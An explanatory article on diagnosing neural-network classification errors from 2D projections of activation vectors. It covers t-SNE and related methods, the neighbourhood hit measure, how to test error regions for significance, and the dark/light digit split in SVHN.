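# Diagnosing a classifier's errors from projections of its activations

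## What is an activation vector, and what does a projection of many of them show?

A neural network is a program that passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A projection draws the vectors that a layer produces for many inputs as points, one for each input, with similar vectors close together. Many networks are classifiers, which means their final output is a class, such as "truck" or "the digit 3". When that class is wrong, the network's designers can learn very little about the cause from the output alone. With a projection, they can examine which inputs lie near a misclassified one, what the misclassified inputs have in common, and whether inputs of one class form one group or several.

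### From an input to a list of numbers

A designer starts with examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the class someone has assigned to it. *A task-and-technique centered survey on visual analytics for deep learning model engineering* (Garcia, Telea and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual workflow, in which the designer splits the examples into two non-overlapping sets. The designer uses the training set to adjust the network's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the labels. The test set is kept out of training because a large network can fit its training examples very well and still do badly on new inputs, which is called overfitting. A misclassification is an input for which the network's class differs from the label, usually because the network is wrong but occasionally because the label is. Accuracy is the share of inputs that are not misclassified.

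Layers consist of neurons, and a neuron is a small formula with one number as its output. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, write the output of neuron $j$ in layer $l$ in two steps:

$$z_j^{(l)} = b_j^{(l)} + \sum_k w_{j,k}^{(l)}\,a_k^{(l-1)}, \qquad a_j^{(l)} = \max\left(0,\; z_j^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $a_k^{(l-1)}$ is the output of neuron $k$ in the previous layer, and the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ are the parameters that training adjusts. The second step applies the rectified linear function, which replaces negative results with zero. This function is very common, but others exist. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 0.5 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 2, and receives the inputs 4, 3 and 1. Then $z = 0.5 + 2 - 3 + 2 = 1.5$, and the output is 1.5. If the third input drops to 0, $z$ becomes −0.5 and the output is 0.

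The activation vector of a layer is the list of its neurons' outputs for one input, $a^{(l)} = (a_1^{(l)}, \ldots, a_N^{(l)})$. We can treat these $N$ numbers as the coordinates of a point in an $N$-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. For example, one of the networks of Rauber and colleagues classifies MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. It takes in 784 pixel values, passes them through four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 1,000 neurons each, and ends in ten output neurons, one per digit. The output layer scales its results so that they are positive and sum to 1, and the largest one gives the predicted class. The network therefore represents each image as six vectors: the pixel values, one activation vector per hidden layer, and the ten output scores.

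Closeness in activation space matters for a diagnosis because, in a network like this one, the output layer receives only the activation vector of the last hidden layer. Two images with nearly identical vectors there must get nearly identical scores, even if they look different to a person. If a picture of a 3 produces almost the same vector as many 5s do, the network will very probably output "5". However, two vectors can lie far apart and still lead to the same class, since training does not require a class to occupy one compact region.

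Convolutional layers, the usual kind in networks for images, need one more step to produce a single vector. Such a layer applies each filter, a small set of weights, at many positions of the image. As Garcia and colleagues point out, each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, whereas an ordinary neuron produces one number. The designer can flatten the layer's output by listing the numbers from all the grids in a fixed order, or can average each grid over its positions to get one number per filter. For example, suppose a network halves the width and height of a 32 × 32 image twice and then has a layer with 64 filters. If the convolutions don't otherwise change the grid size, each filter produces an 8 × 8 grid. Flattening then gives a vector of 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, and averaging gives a vector of 64.

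The choice between flattening and averaging affects which images count as similar. A flattened vector records where in the image each filter responded, so the same object at the left and at the right edge may give two distant vectors. Averaging keeps only how strongly each filter responded overall. Rauber and colleagues avoided this choice by taking activations only from fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives all outputs of the previous layer and produces a single number.

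### Drawing the vectors on a plane

A projection assigns two coordinates to each activation vector. For 2,000 test images and a layer of 1,000 neurons, the input is a table of 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the output is 2,000 points on a plane. No method can preserve all the distances between the vectors. In ten dimensions, for example, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. Methods differ mainly in which distances they fail to preserve.

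Principal components analysis (PCA) is the standard linear method. It finds the direction in activation space along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and uses each vector's position along these two directions as its coordinates. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. The projection never moves two nearby vectors apart, but it can put two distant vectors on the same spot because it discards every difference along the other 998 directions. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) object in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that linear methods concentrate on keeping dissimilar points far apart, whereas for data that lie on a curved surface within the space, it is usually more important to keep very similar points together.

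Their own method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), is designed for the second goal. Most published plots of activations use it.

First, t-SNE turns distances between activation vectors into similarities. For a vector $x_i$, it centres a bell curve (a Gaussian) on $x_i$ and gives every other vector $x_j$ a share according to the height of the curve at its distance:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

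The shares for one $x_i$ sum to 1. Near neighbours get most of the total, and distant vectors get practically nothing.

The width $\sigma_i$ determines how close another vector must be to count as near, and it differs for every vector. The designer sets it indirectly by choosing the perplexity, $2^{H}$, where $H = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they spread. If exactly 30 neighbours had equal shares and all other vectors had none, $H$ would be $\log_2 30$ and the perplexity 30, so we can read the perplexity as the effective number of neighbours. For each vector, the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives the chosen perplexity. The curve is therefore narrower where vectors are crowded than where they are sparse. As a result, the size of a group on the plane is a poor guide to its spread in activation space. Van der Maaten and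 Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities, used 40 in their own experiments, and report that results are fairly robust to the choice.

Next, the algorithm combines the two shares of each pair into one similarity, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of vectors. This guarantees that even a vector far from all the others has some weight in the result. Otherwise, its position in the drawing would be nearly arbitrary, a serious problem for anyone studying unusual inputs.

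The points on the plane get similarities too, but from a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

where $y_i$ is the position of input $i$ on the plane. This is a Student t-distribution, the "t" in the name, and it falls off far more slowly than a bell curve. The reason is a shortage of room. A plane has much less space at moderate distances than a space of many dimensions has, so that moderately distant neighbours have to go further out than their true distance. Before the division by the total, a similarity of one hundredth of the maximum corresponds to a distance of about 2.1 under the bell curve $\exp(-d^2)$ and of about 9.9 under the t curve. The slow fall-off lets the method put moderately dissimilar inputs well apart without a penalty. An earlier version of the method, SNE,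 used the bell curve on both sides, and its drawings tended to squeeze everything together in the middle, with no gaps between groups.

What remains is to find positions for which the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$C = \sum_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

$C$ is zero only if the two sets of similarities agree everywhere, and it penalizes separating similar inputs more directly than placing dissimilar ones together. If two similar inputs are drawn far apart, with $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.001$, the pair adds about 0.06 to $C$, using natural logarithms. If the values are swapped, so that two dissimilar inputs lie side by side, the pair adds about −0.003. This second error is penalized only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ sum to 1 and a larger value for this pair leaves less for the others. van der Maaten and Hinton describe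 this imbalance for SNE. In t-SNE, the slow fall-off adds a noticeable repulsion between dissimilar points that have landed close together, which partly offsets the imbalance, though false neighbours still occur.

The algorithm starts with all points scattered at random in a tiny cloud and reduces $C$ by gradient descent, moving the points in many small steps. At each step, two points attract each other if their $p_{ij}$ exceeds their $q_{ij}$ and repel each other if it is smaller, and each point moves a little in the direction of the total force on it. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps and multiplied all the $p_{ij}$ by 4 for the first 50, so that groups would contract early and have empty space to move past one another. Because the start is random, two runs on the same vectors can give different drawings. The axes have no meaning of their own, and unlike PCA, the method gives no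 formula for placing a new input.

The original t-SNE compares every pair of inputs, which makes it impractical for many more than 10,000. In *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, van der Maaten (2014) approximated the forces between points so that computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs (as $N \log N$), making t-SNE practical for data sets with millions of inputs. Rauber and colleagues used this faster version with its default settings, and limited each test-set drawing to 2,000 images only to keep it legible.

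UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection; McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) is another widely used method. It links each vector only to its $k$ nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, whereas the original t-SNE computes a similarity for every pair. It then minimises a cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that directly penalises placing unlinked points close together on the plane as well as placing linked points far apart. It normally starts from a layout computed from the graph instead of random positions.

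### Colours, and a number for how well they separate

None of the three methods, as described, uses class labels to place the points. They use only the activation vectors, and the designer adds the labels afterwards by colouring the finished drawing. In van der Maaten and Hinton's own drawings, for example, class information determines only the colour or symbol of a point, not its coordinates. If points of one colour gather in one place, the vectors themselves must therefore be similar. Rauber and colleagues relied on this when they found the digits fairly well separated in an untrained network, since neither the network nor the projection had used the labels.

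The training labels shaped a trained network's weights, and the weights shape every activation vector, so we should expect some separation by class among training images. Test images are better material because their labels affect neither the weights nor the images' positions in the projection.

Colour can also show the errors. Rauber and colleagues draw each correctly classified test input as a dot in the colour of its class, and each misclassified one as a triangle in the colour of the class that the network wrongly chose. The designer can then select points on the screen and look at the images behind them, a step known as brushing. Without it, the designer cannot tell from the coordinates whether two images lie close together because of their shape, their background or something else.

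Rauber and colleagues used the neighbourhood hit to compare projections without judging them by eye. A point's neighbourhood hit is the share of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the projection that belong to its own class, and they set $k = 6$. Suppose a point stands for an image labelled 3, and its six nearest neighbours are labelled 5, 5, 3, 5, 3 and 5. Two of the six match, so the point's neighbourhood hit is 2/6, or about 33%. A point like this, whose neighbours mostly belong to another class, is a visual outlier. For a point deep inside a group of 3s, all six neighbours would match and the neighbourhood hit would be 100%.

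The neighbourhood hit of a whole projection is the average of the hits of all its points. If a projection had only three points, with hits of 6/6, 5/6 and 2/6, the average would be 13/18, or 72%. Ten classes of equal size, mixed at random, would give about 10%. The values Rauber and colleagues report range from about 21%, for an untrained network on photographs of house numbers, to about 98%, for a trained network on handwritten digits.

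The number takes labels into account but not predictions, so the network may well correctly classify a visual outlier with a hit of 33%. It also counts neighbours on the plane, not in activation space, so a low value can mean either that the layer fails to separate the classes or that the projection has lost the separation. Counting the six nearest neighbours among the activation vectors themselves would help to distinguish these cases, but it requires a second calculation.

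### From illustration to diagnosis

Researchers tried to draw the inside of neural networks before t-SNE existed. Garcia and colleagues trace the pioneering work to the beginning of the century, when small networks were drawn as coloured grids of parameters or as diagrams of nodes and links, formats that do not scale to networks with millions of connections. Projections avoid this problem because each point represents an input rather than a neuron, so a wider layer makes the vectors longer without adding points.

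The 2008 paper on t-SNE contained two observations that later became central to the study of errors, although its vectors were raw pixel values and no classifier was involved. In a plot of 6,000 handwritten digits, van der Maaten and Hinton noticed that most of the points lying with the wrong class were distorted digits, many of them hard to identify. In a plot of face photographs, ten for each of 40 people, some people's photographs split into two groups, usually because the head faced a different way in some of them or because the expression or glasses differed. Both patterns reflected properties of the images, and researchers could study a network's mistakes this way only once they plotted activation vectors instead of pixels.

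In the following years, machine-learning researchers began to plot the activations of hidden layers in papers on music audio, speech, image recognition and a game-playing program. According to Rauber and colleagues, these plots served as high-level evidence that a model worked, because visible separation between the classes implied that the network had learned something useful. Using a plot this way requires no brushing and no attention to stray points. In a paper that appeared in January 2017, Rauber and colleagues claimed to be the first to analyse in detail what a designer can learn about a classification system from such projections. They compared networks before and after training, looked up the images behind the visual outliers, and in one case changed how they prepared the images because of a pattern in the plot.

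By 2018, surveys of the field described this practice. In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) invented an example to represent work they often found in the literature, in which developers use t-SNE to view a convolutional network's activations after training. Garcia and colleagues described how to use a projection for diagnosis. A designer finds wrongly predicted inputs in the projection, compares them with inputs that have similar activations, and forms a hypothesis about why the error happened. For this procedure they cite only the paper by Rauber and colleagues, and Alexandru Telea is an author of both, so the passage shows how one group recommended working and is not independent evidence that the hypotheses are correct.

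## How does a designer find what misclassified inputs have in common?

The procedure that Garcia and colleagues recommend leaves open which comparisons to make and when to believe the result. A fuller version has seven steps:

1. Run the test inputs through the trained network and store an activation vector for each, usually from the last hidden layer.
2. Project the vectors onto a plane.
3. Colour the points by true class.
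4. Mark the errors, and show for each one which class the network chose.
5. Brush the errors.
6. Compare each error with correctly classified inputs that lie near it.
7. State a hypothesis about the cause, and test it on inputs that played no part in suggesting it.

If the network outputs "5" for a picture of a 3, the point will usually lie near the 5s. Giving it the colour of the 3s makes it stand out but hides the network's output, while with the colour of the 5s it differs from its neighbours only in shape. A designer can show both the correct digit and the network's output by outlining the point in a second colour, or by making an interactive drawing with several colourings. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes such an interactive drawing for a network that separates real astronomical detections from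 false ones. It is a UMAP projection of the last hidden layer, with overlays for the type of error, the predicted probability, the model's uncertainty and the strength of the signal in the image.

To compare a misclassified input with its neighbours, a designer needs two sets of correctly classified inputs. If an image of a 3 lies among the 5s in the projection, the nearby 5s may show what it resembles, and ordinary 3s from elsewhere in the projection may show what it lacks.

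MathWorks' *View Network Behavior Using tsne*, a MATLAB tutorial, uses a network that sorts photographs of food into nine classes. t-SNE plots each of about 340 photographs kept out of training as a point, based on its nine output probabilities. The point for one hamburger photograph lies in the middle of the French fries points, and the network classified it as French fries. The photograph shows a hamburger in the foreground and some fries at the edge. The tutorial first presents the fries as the cause of the error, but it ends with the advice that a projection doesn't show why an error occurred. The designer has to form a hypothesis from the contents of the image and test it on other data, or with tools that measure which parts of the image affect the output.

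A designer may suspect different causes depending on whether the errors are isolated points, are scattered through a region where classes mix, or form a tight group.

### Single visual outliers

Rauber and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the activations of the last hidden layer of their trained MNIST network. The network misclassified only 17 of the 2,000 test digits (99.15% accuracy), so a designer can look at each error. One is a 3 that the network classified as a 5 and that t-SNE placed near the 5s. It looks enough like a 5 that the mistake is understandable, and Rauber and colleagues found that the outliers were often images that people would also find hard to classify.

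They take this as a sign that positions in the drawing predict the network's output. This is unsurprising for the last hidden layer, because the network computes its output from the same vector. Saying that a misclassified image lies among the 5s is therefore nearly the same as saying that the network classified it as a 5, and explains little by itself. The useful information is in the images next to it.

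The network for house numbers (SVHN) provides a less obvious case. In the projection, a photograph of a 9 lies near the dark 2s on light backgrounds, which form a separate group from the light 2s. The photograph has a dark border to the right of the digit, and the two together could pass for a malformed 2. Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced practitioner might have guessed this without the projection, and claim only that the neighbouring group provides extra evidence. They report no test of the explanation, so it remains a plausible guess.

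Sometimes the label is at fault. In a sample of SVHN training images, the convolutional network made only two errors, and brushing revealed that one of them had the wrong label. Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018), in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, rank inputs by how likely this is, using the output probabilities alone:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\max} + (1 - p_{\text{label}})}{2}$$

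Here $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability the network gives any class, and $p_{\text{label}}$ is the probability it gives the labelled class. An image labelled "5" that gets 0.95 for "3" and 0.02 for "5" scores 0.965, while one that gets 0.50 for "3" and 0.40 for "5" scores only 0.55. With their techniques, Bäuerle and colleagues found a frog labelled "cat" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a 3 labelled "5" in MNIST. A confident network can also be wrong about a correctly labelled image, so a person still has to look at the image. The score mainly helps decide which outliers to brush first.

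A visual outlier can still be classified correctly. Among the SVHN training images, Rauber and colleagues noticed two 7s next to the 1s. Both resemble 1s, but the network classified them correctly. Rauber and colleagues suggest that the output layer may have learned to work around a poor representation of these images, a form of overfitting, and that the network might misread similar 7s as 1s in future. They also advise caution with small sets of points. The two 7s could instead be false neighbours of the 1s, in which case the output layer would have had nothing to work around. Running the network on new 7s of the same shape would help settle this.

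A network can classify an input correctly even when some of the input's true neighbours in activation space belong to another class. *NObSP* (2026), a paper on a method for decomposing a network's output, describes a network that correctly classified an image of an Arabian camel with probability 0.91, although the image's nearest neighbours included African elephants in similar outdoor settings. If the network had misclassified the camel, a designer might well have blamed the setting, but the correct result shows that this explanation would have been weak.

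An isolated outlier and its label are worth examining closely, but they rarely justify changing the network, because a designer can find something unusual about almost any single image.

### Confusion zones

CIFAR-10 is much harder for the convolutional network of Rauber and colleagues, which classified 78.7% of the 2,000 test images correctly. The other 426 are too many to explain one at a time. The neighbourhood hit was 53.43%, so on average about three of a point's six nearest neighbours shared its class. The groups overlap most in the centre of the projection, where most of the errors also lie. Single outliers also appear outside this confusion zone, such as an automobile among the trucks that looks a lot like a truck.

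A confusion zone suggests that the layer lacks features to separate the classes involved. The cause may be the network, its training or the images, some of which may be ambiguous even to people. Rauber and colleagues recommend comparing the test images with a sample of training images. If both are badly mixed, the network may not have learned the task properly. If only the test images are badly mixed, the network may be overfitting.

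On SVHN, for example, their simpler network, which has no convolutional layers, had a neighbourhood hit of 71% on training images and 67% on test images. It therefore separated the digits poorly even on images it had trained on, and most of its training errors lay in a badly separated area in the centre of the projection. The convolutional network did better on both sets, with 94% and 85%, but the gap between them was larger.

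The brushed images in a confusion zone can include several kinds of error, so a designer should first sort them by true and predicted class. If most are cats classified as dogs or dogs classified as cats, the next step is to find what distinguishes these animals from the ones the network got right. If the errors are spread evenly over many pairs of classes, a single shared trait is less likely, and poor image quality or insufficient training is a better guess.

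The amount of visible mixing is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Rauber and colleagues point out that clear separation implies the classes are easy to tell apart, but they can be easy to tell apart even when the separation is poor. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) describes an informal test of how well people can judge accuracy from such drawings. The drawings showed an MNIST network at four stages of training, three with an accuracy above 90% and one with about 70%. Coworkers picked out the weak one about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time by guessing, so the drawings contained some information, but not much for such a large difference in accuracy.

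### Compact groups of errors

The third pattern is a tight group in which many points have the same true class and the same wrong prediction. This pattern is the most promising for a designer because one cause may account for many errors. The cause could be a property of the images, such as an unusual background, or a systematic mistake in the labels.

Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish a labeller who makes a slip on one image from one who misunderstands a class and mislabels many images in the same way. To find misunderstandings, they count the inputs for each combination of label and prediction and start with the largest count. In MNIST, 1s and 7s are candidates because people write them differently in Europe and North America. A projection can show whether the images in a combination resemble one another, which the count does not. For example, 40 images with the label "1" and the prediction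 "7" might form one tight group or be scattered across the projection.

*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) describes an experiment in which the researchers created the errors themselves. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and then changed the labels of 90% of the T-shirts in the test data to "trouser", so that the network's correct answers for these pictures counted as errors. In their drawings of the layer's neurons, the activations for the mislabeled T-shirts closely resembled those for correctly classified T-shirts.

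However, a real pair of trousers that the network mistook for a T-shirt could produce similar activations. The designer therefore has to look at the pictures to find out whether the network or the label is wrong, which takes seconds when the pictures are clear. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) gives an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fifty images labelled "tiger cat" formed two groups, one of which consisted of tigers.

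### Do errors come from uncommon activations?

In *Coloring the Black Box*, Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019) propose a general way to locate a classifier's errors. They recorded the outputs of all 2,400 hidden neurons (12 layers of 200) in an MNIST classifier. They then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the outputs for each input into two numbers and reconstruct the outputs from those two. The two numbers are the input's coordinates in a drawing. Unlike t-SNE, the autoencoder can place a new input immediately. They also trained a third network to estimate the size of the classifier's error from the two coordinates.

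In the resulting drawing, each digit has its own region, and the misclassified digits tend to lie between regions. A 4 that the classifier labeled a 2 activated the neurons only weakly, and its point lies between the 4s and the 2s. Another digit is a 6 that the classifier labeled a 4, possibly because its loop is so small. It activated many of the neurons typical of 6s and many typical of 4s, and its point lies about halfway between the two groups. Pardo and colleagues conclude that misclassified inputs result from uncommon hidden activations.

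Their own results for CIFAR-10 are evidence against this as a general rule. For MNIST, the estimated error of misclassified digits was on average 100 to 1,000 times that of correctly classified ones, but for CIFAR-10 the difference was much less clear. Many cats lie inside the region of the dogs, and many dogs inside the region of the cats. The third network gives these inputs a low expected error because their activations, though unusual for their own class, are very common overall and look like those of legitimate members of the other class.

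"Uncommon" also combines two properties that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, treat separately. Their method estimates how densely the training examples of each class $c$ surround an input's activation vector $z$:

$$\hat{f}(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d \, r_c(z)^d}$$

Here $\eta$ is a fixed share of the class's training examples, $r_c(z)$ is the distance from $z$ within which that share lies, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $V_d$ is a constant. A shorter distance means a higher density. An input is atypical if the density of its predicted class is low. It is ambiguous if another class is nearly as probable as the predicted one, given the densities and sizes of the classes.

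For example, if two classes are of equal size, an input with densities of 100 for "cat" and 90 for "dog" is ambiguous but not atypical, and one with 0.01 for "cat" and 0.00001 for "dog" is atypical but not ambiguous. Li and colleagues show on a simple artificial data set that each measure misses errors that the other finds. They combine the two to decide which unlabelled test inputs people should check first, and in their own evaluation the combination beat 23 other methods in 14 of 18 comparisons. But a cat with densities of 100 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat" is neither ambiguous nor atypical for its predicted class, "dog", so neither measure would flag it. The score in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), which compares an input's activations across layers with those typical of the predicted class, should have the same difficulty.

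Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested how well distance from the training data predicts errors on photographs of skin and ultrasound images of the breast. They measured the chance that a random correct prediction gets a better score than a random wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The distance from an activation vector to the nearest class centre, adjusted for the spread of the class, reached 62% and 58% for two networks on the skin images, and 53% and 52% on the ultrasound images. The network's highest output probability did better, at 62% to 66%. The distances came from an early layer, but Anthony and Kamnitsas report the same pattern for other layers, without giving the numbers.

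The highest output probability only partly indicates whether a prediction is wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) showed that it tends to be lower for errors than for correct predictions. But *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026), a study of eye scans, reports a non-trivial number of errors in which the highest probability was about 0.5 to 0.8 and the true class received less than about 0.3.

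Errors can even have their own typical pattern. *CLUE* (2025) uses PCA to plot changes in a language model's activations, with one point for each attempt at a task. Successes and failures overlap in the early layers but form separate, compact groups in the final layers. The gaps between classes are a sensible place to start looking for errors, but a designer who looks only there will miss those deep inside the wrong class.

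### Counting the errors in a region

People readily see groups in randomly scattered points, so the designer should check that a suspicious region contains more errors than expected. Suppose a network misclassifies 120 of 2,000 test inputs, or 6%, and the designer notices a region of 60 points with 18 errors, or 30%. If errors were spread evenly, we would expect 60 × 0.06 = 3.6 errors there, so the region has five times as many as expected.

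To see whether chance could produce this, imagine drawing 60 of the 2,000 inputs at random. The probability of getting at least 18 of the 120 errors is

$$P(X \geq 18) = \sum_{x=18}^{60} \frac{\binom{120}{x}\binom{1880}{60-x}}{\binom{2000}{60}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about three in a billion. The number of errors in such a draw has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so 18 is roughly eight standard deviations above the expected value.

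This calculation assumes that the designer chose the region before seeing the errors, which is almost never true. A less extreme region might have 9 errors among 60 points, two and a half times the expected number. For one region chosen in advance, the probability of 9 or more errors is about 0.8%. But 2,000 points make up 33 separate regions of 60, and the chance that at least one of them has 9 or more errors is about 24%, even if the errors are random. The designer also chooses the region's size and shape, and can bend its outline to take in one more error or leave out a few correct points. With enough freedom, anyone can draw a line around 18 errors and hardly anything else, so even a probability of three in a billion means little if the designer drew the outline to fit the errors.

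The remedy is to count again on fresh data. t-SNE has no formula for placing new inputs, so the designer can project 4,000 test inputs together but show the error marks for only a random 2,000. Hiding the other marks doesn't change the positions, because the projection doesn't use them. The designer outlines a region using the visible marks, fixes the outline, and only then reveals the rest. Suppose the region contains 50 of the inputs whose marks were hidden, and the error rate among all such inputs is again 6%. We would then expect three errors in the region. If there are 13, the excess is real, though smaller than it first looked, as is usual for a region picked because it was extreme. If there are four, the original excess was probably luck.

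Confirming that a region has excess errors doesn't identify their cause. Errors are common wherever classes mix, so almost any such region would pass this test. Before claiming that a region has a special problem, the designer should compare it with others where the classes mix to a similar degree. If those also have error rates of around 30%, the 18 errors need no separate explanation. Automated searches for groups of errors must also account for chance findings, since they can examine far more candidate groups than a person can.

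### Testing a shared trait

Suppose the region holds up and the designer brushes the 18 errors. Fifteen of them, or 83%, have a dark border beside the object. It is tempting to conclude that the border causes the errors, but the conclusion depends on the 42 correctly classified inputs in the same region. Here are two possibilities:

| | Errors with a border | Correct inputs with a border | Error rate with a border | Error rate without a border |
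|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border common everywhere in the region | 15 of 18 | 35 of 42 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Border concentrated among the errors | 15 of 18 | 6 of 42 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |

A border that is common among both the errors and the correct predictions may explain why these images lie together, but it does not distinguish the two groups. If it is concentrated among the errors, it is a serious candidate for explaining them. A designer who brushes only the errors cannot tell which case applies, because the same 15 borders appear either way.

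To make the comparison fairer, whoever decides whether an image has a border should not know which images are errors, because people tend to judge unclear cases in favor of their hypothesis. The designer should also repeat the count on new images. The designer chose both the region and the trait after looking at the original data, and 18 images will nearly always share some trait if there are enough possible traits to choose from.

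Even then, the border may only accompany the real cause. For instance, images with borders may come from a camera that also blurs them. The most direct check is to change only the trait. Anthony and Kamnitsas did this for 478 medical images that contained either a ruler or written annotations, which the networks had never seen in training. They covered each ruler or annotation with a patch from the same image, smoothed the edges, and compared the network's diagnosis before and after.

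Some diagnoses were wrong only when the artefact was present, and others were right only when it was present. Comparing error rates on images with and without rulers would have partly hidden this, because the two effects offset each other. The patch itself could also change the diagnosis, so a careful designer would put similar patches on images without artefacts to see how often that happens.

For the SVHN photograph of a 9, the equivalent test is to paint over the dark border and run the network again. If the output changes from "2" to "9", the border contributed to that error. To find out whether it contributes to other errors, the designer can repeat the test on more photographs, including ones the network already classifies correctly.

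## What does it mean when one class splits into separate groups?

In a class split, one class appears as two or more separate groups of activation vectors. The SVHN network that separated dark 2s from light ones split every other digit the same way. A designer who sees a split has to decide whether it needs correcting. Rauber and colleagues responded by changing the images, and accuracy improved, but their experiment doesn't show why.

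### Dark digits and light digits

Each of the ten SVHN classes formed two groups in the projection of the convolutional network's last hidden layer. The simpler network, a multilayer perceptron, showed the same pattern less clearly. When Rauber and colleagues selected points in each group, they found dark digits on light backgrounds in one group of each pair and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They knew of no earlier description of this pattern, although hundreds of publications had used the data set.

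Whether a digit is darker or lighter than its background (its polarity) does not affect which digit it is. Rauber and colleagues therefore supposed that the networks would do better without this variation. On their project page, they call the distinction a "useless thing to learn".

To remove it, they converted each image to greyscale, blurred it slightly and applied the Sobel operator, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. The operator subtracts the brightness on the left of the pixel from that on the right to get $G_x$, does the same vertically to get $G_y$, and combines the two:

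$$G = \sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2}$$

The resulting image is bright along edges and dark elsewhere. Suppose a vertical edge separates a dark area with brightness 50 from a light area with brightness 200, on a scale from 0 to 255. The operator gives the three pixels on each side weights of 1, 2 and 1, so $G_x = 4 \times 200 - 4 \times 50 = 600$. In a negative of the image, the two values are 205 and 55, and $G_x = -600$. Squaring removes the sign, so $G$ is 600 in both cases.

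Rauber and colleagues then trained both networks again on the filtered images, with these results on the test set:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Additional correct images | Gain in neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 77.38% | 81.34% | 3.96 | 1,030 | 9.06 |
| Convolutional network | 93.76% | 94.41% | 0.65 | 169 | 1.43 |

The split disappeared from both projections. Rauber and colleagues say the convolutional network gained only a little because it had less room to improve and its own filters can already do much of what the Sobel operator does.

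Rauber and colleagues also found the split in a single neuron. They scored how well each of the 512 neurons in the convolutional network's last hidden layer distinguishes each digit from the other nine. Neuron 460 scored highly for 3. When they coloured every point by this neuron's output, it was high for only one of the two groups of 3s, the one with light backgrounds. It was also high for a 5 on a light background that looks somewhat like a 3. They conclude that neuron 460 is responsible for finding this group of 3s, but they report no test of this, such as setting the neuron's output to zero and counting how many 3s on light backgrounds the network then misses.

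The rectified linear function makes such a division likely. A neuron with no bias that subtracts the brightness on the left of an edge from the brightness on the right outputs 150 for the edge above. For the negative, the subtraction gives −150, which the function replaces with zero, so another neuron must detect the same edge with the opposite polarity.

### Did the split cause the errors?

The filtered images were easier for these networks, but polarity may not be the reason, because the filter also removes other kinds of variation found in photographs of house numbers. Converting to greyscale discards colour, and blurring removes fine noise. Adding 30 to every pixel in the example leaves $G$ at 600, so the filter also removes differences in overall brightness, along with most gradual shading.

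Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that local contrast normalisation, another kind of preprocessing, was already known to improve results on SVHN in some cases. They remark that nobody had justified it by the difference between dark and light digits. That difference cannot justify it, because the usual form of the method preserves the difference. This form subtracts from each pixel the average brightness of its surroundings and divides the result by their standard deviation, so an image and its negative give the same values with opposite signs. Any benefit must come from something else, most likely more even lighting.

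The comparison between the two networks doesn't support their argument either. The convolutional network had the clearer split, yet it made far fewer errors and gained less from the filter. However, the architectures differ too much for this to be strong evidence. Each version of each network also has only one accuracy figure. Retraining a network from different random weights usually changes its accuracy slightly, so part of the convolutional network's 0.65-point gain could be luck. The multilayer perceptron's 3.96-point gain is harder to explain that way.

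Some evidence that polarity matters comes from work on augmentation, in which designers randomly alter training images to give the network more varied examples. *AutoAugment* (2018) describes an automatic search for the most useful alterations. Inverting the image was among the most common choices for SVHN, but the search almost never used it for CIFAR-10. *Learning Optimal Data Augmentation Policies via Bayesian Optimization for Image Classification Tasks* (2019) reports the same contrast with a different search method. In *TrivialAugment* (2021), a set of alterations without inversion performed very well on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN.

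Training on digits of both polarities therefore seems to help on SVHN. This partly supports Rauber and colleagues, although augmentation gives the network more variation, whereas their filter gives it less. It also doesn't show whether the two groups of activation vectors were related to the errors.

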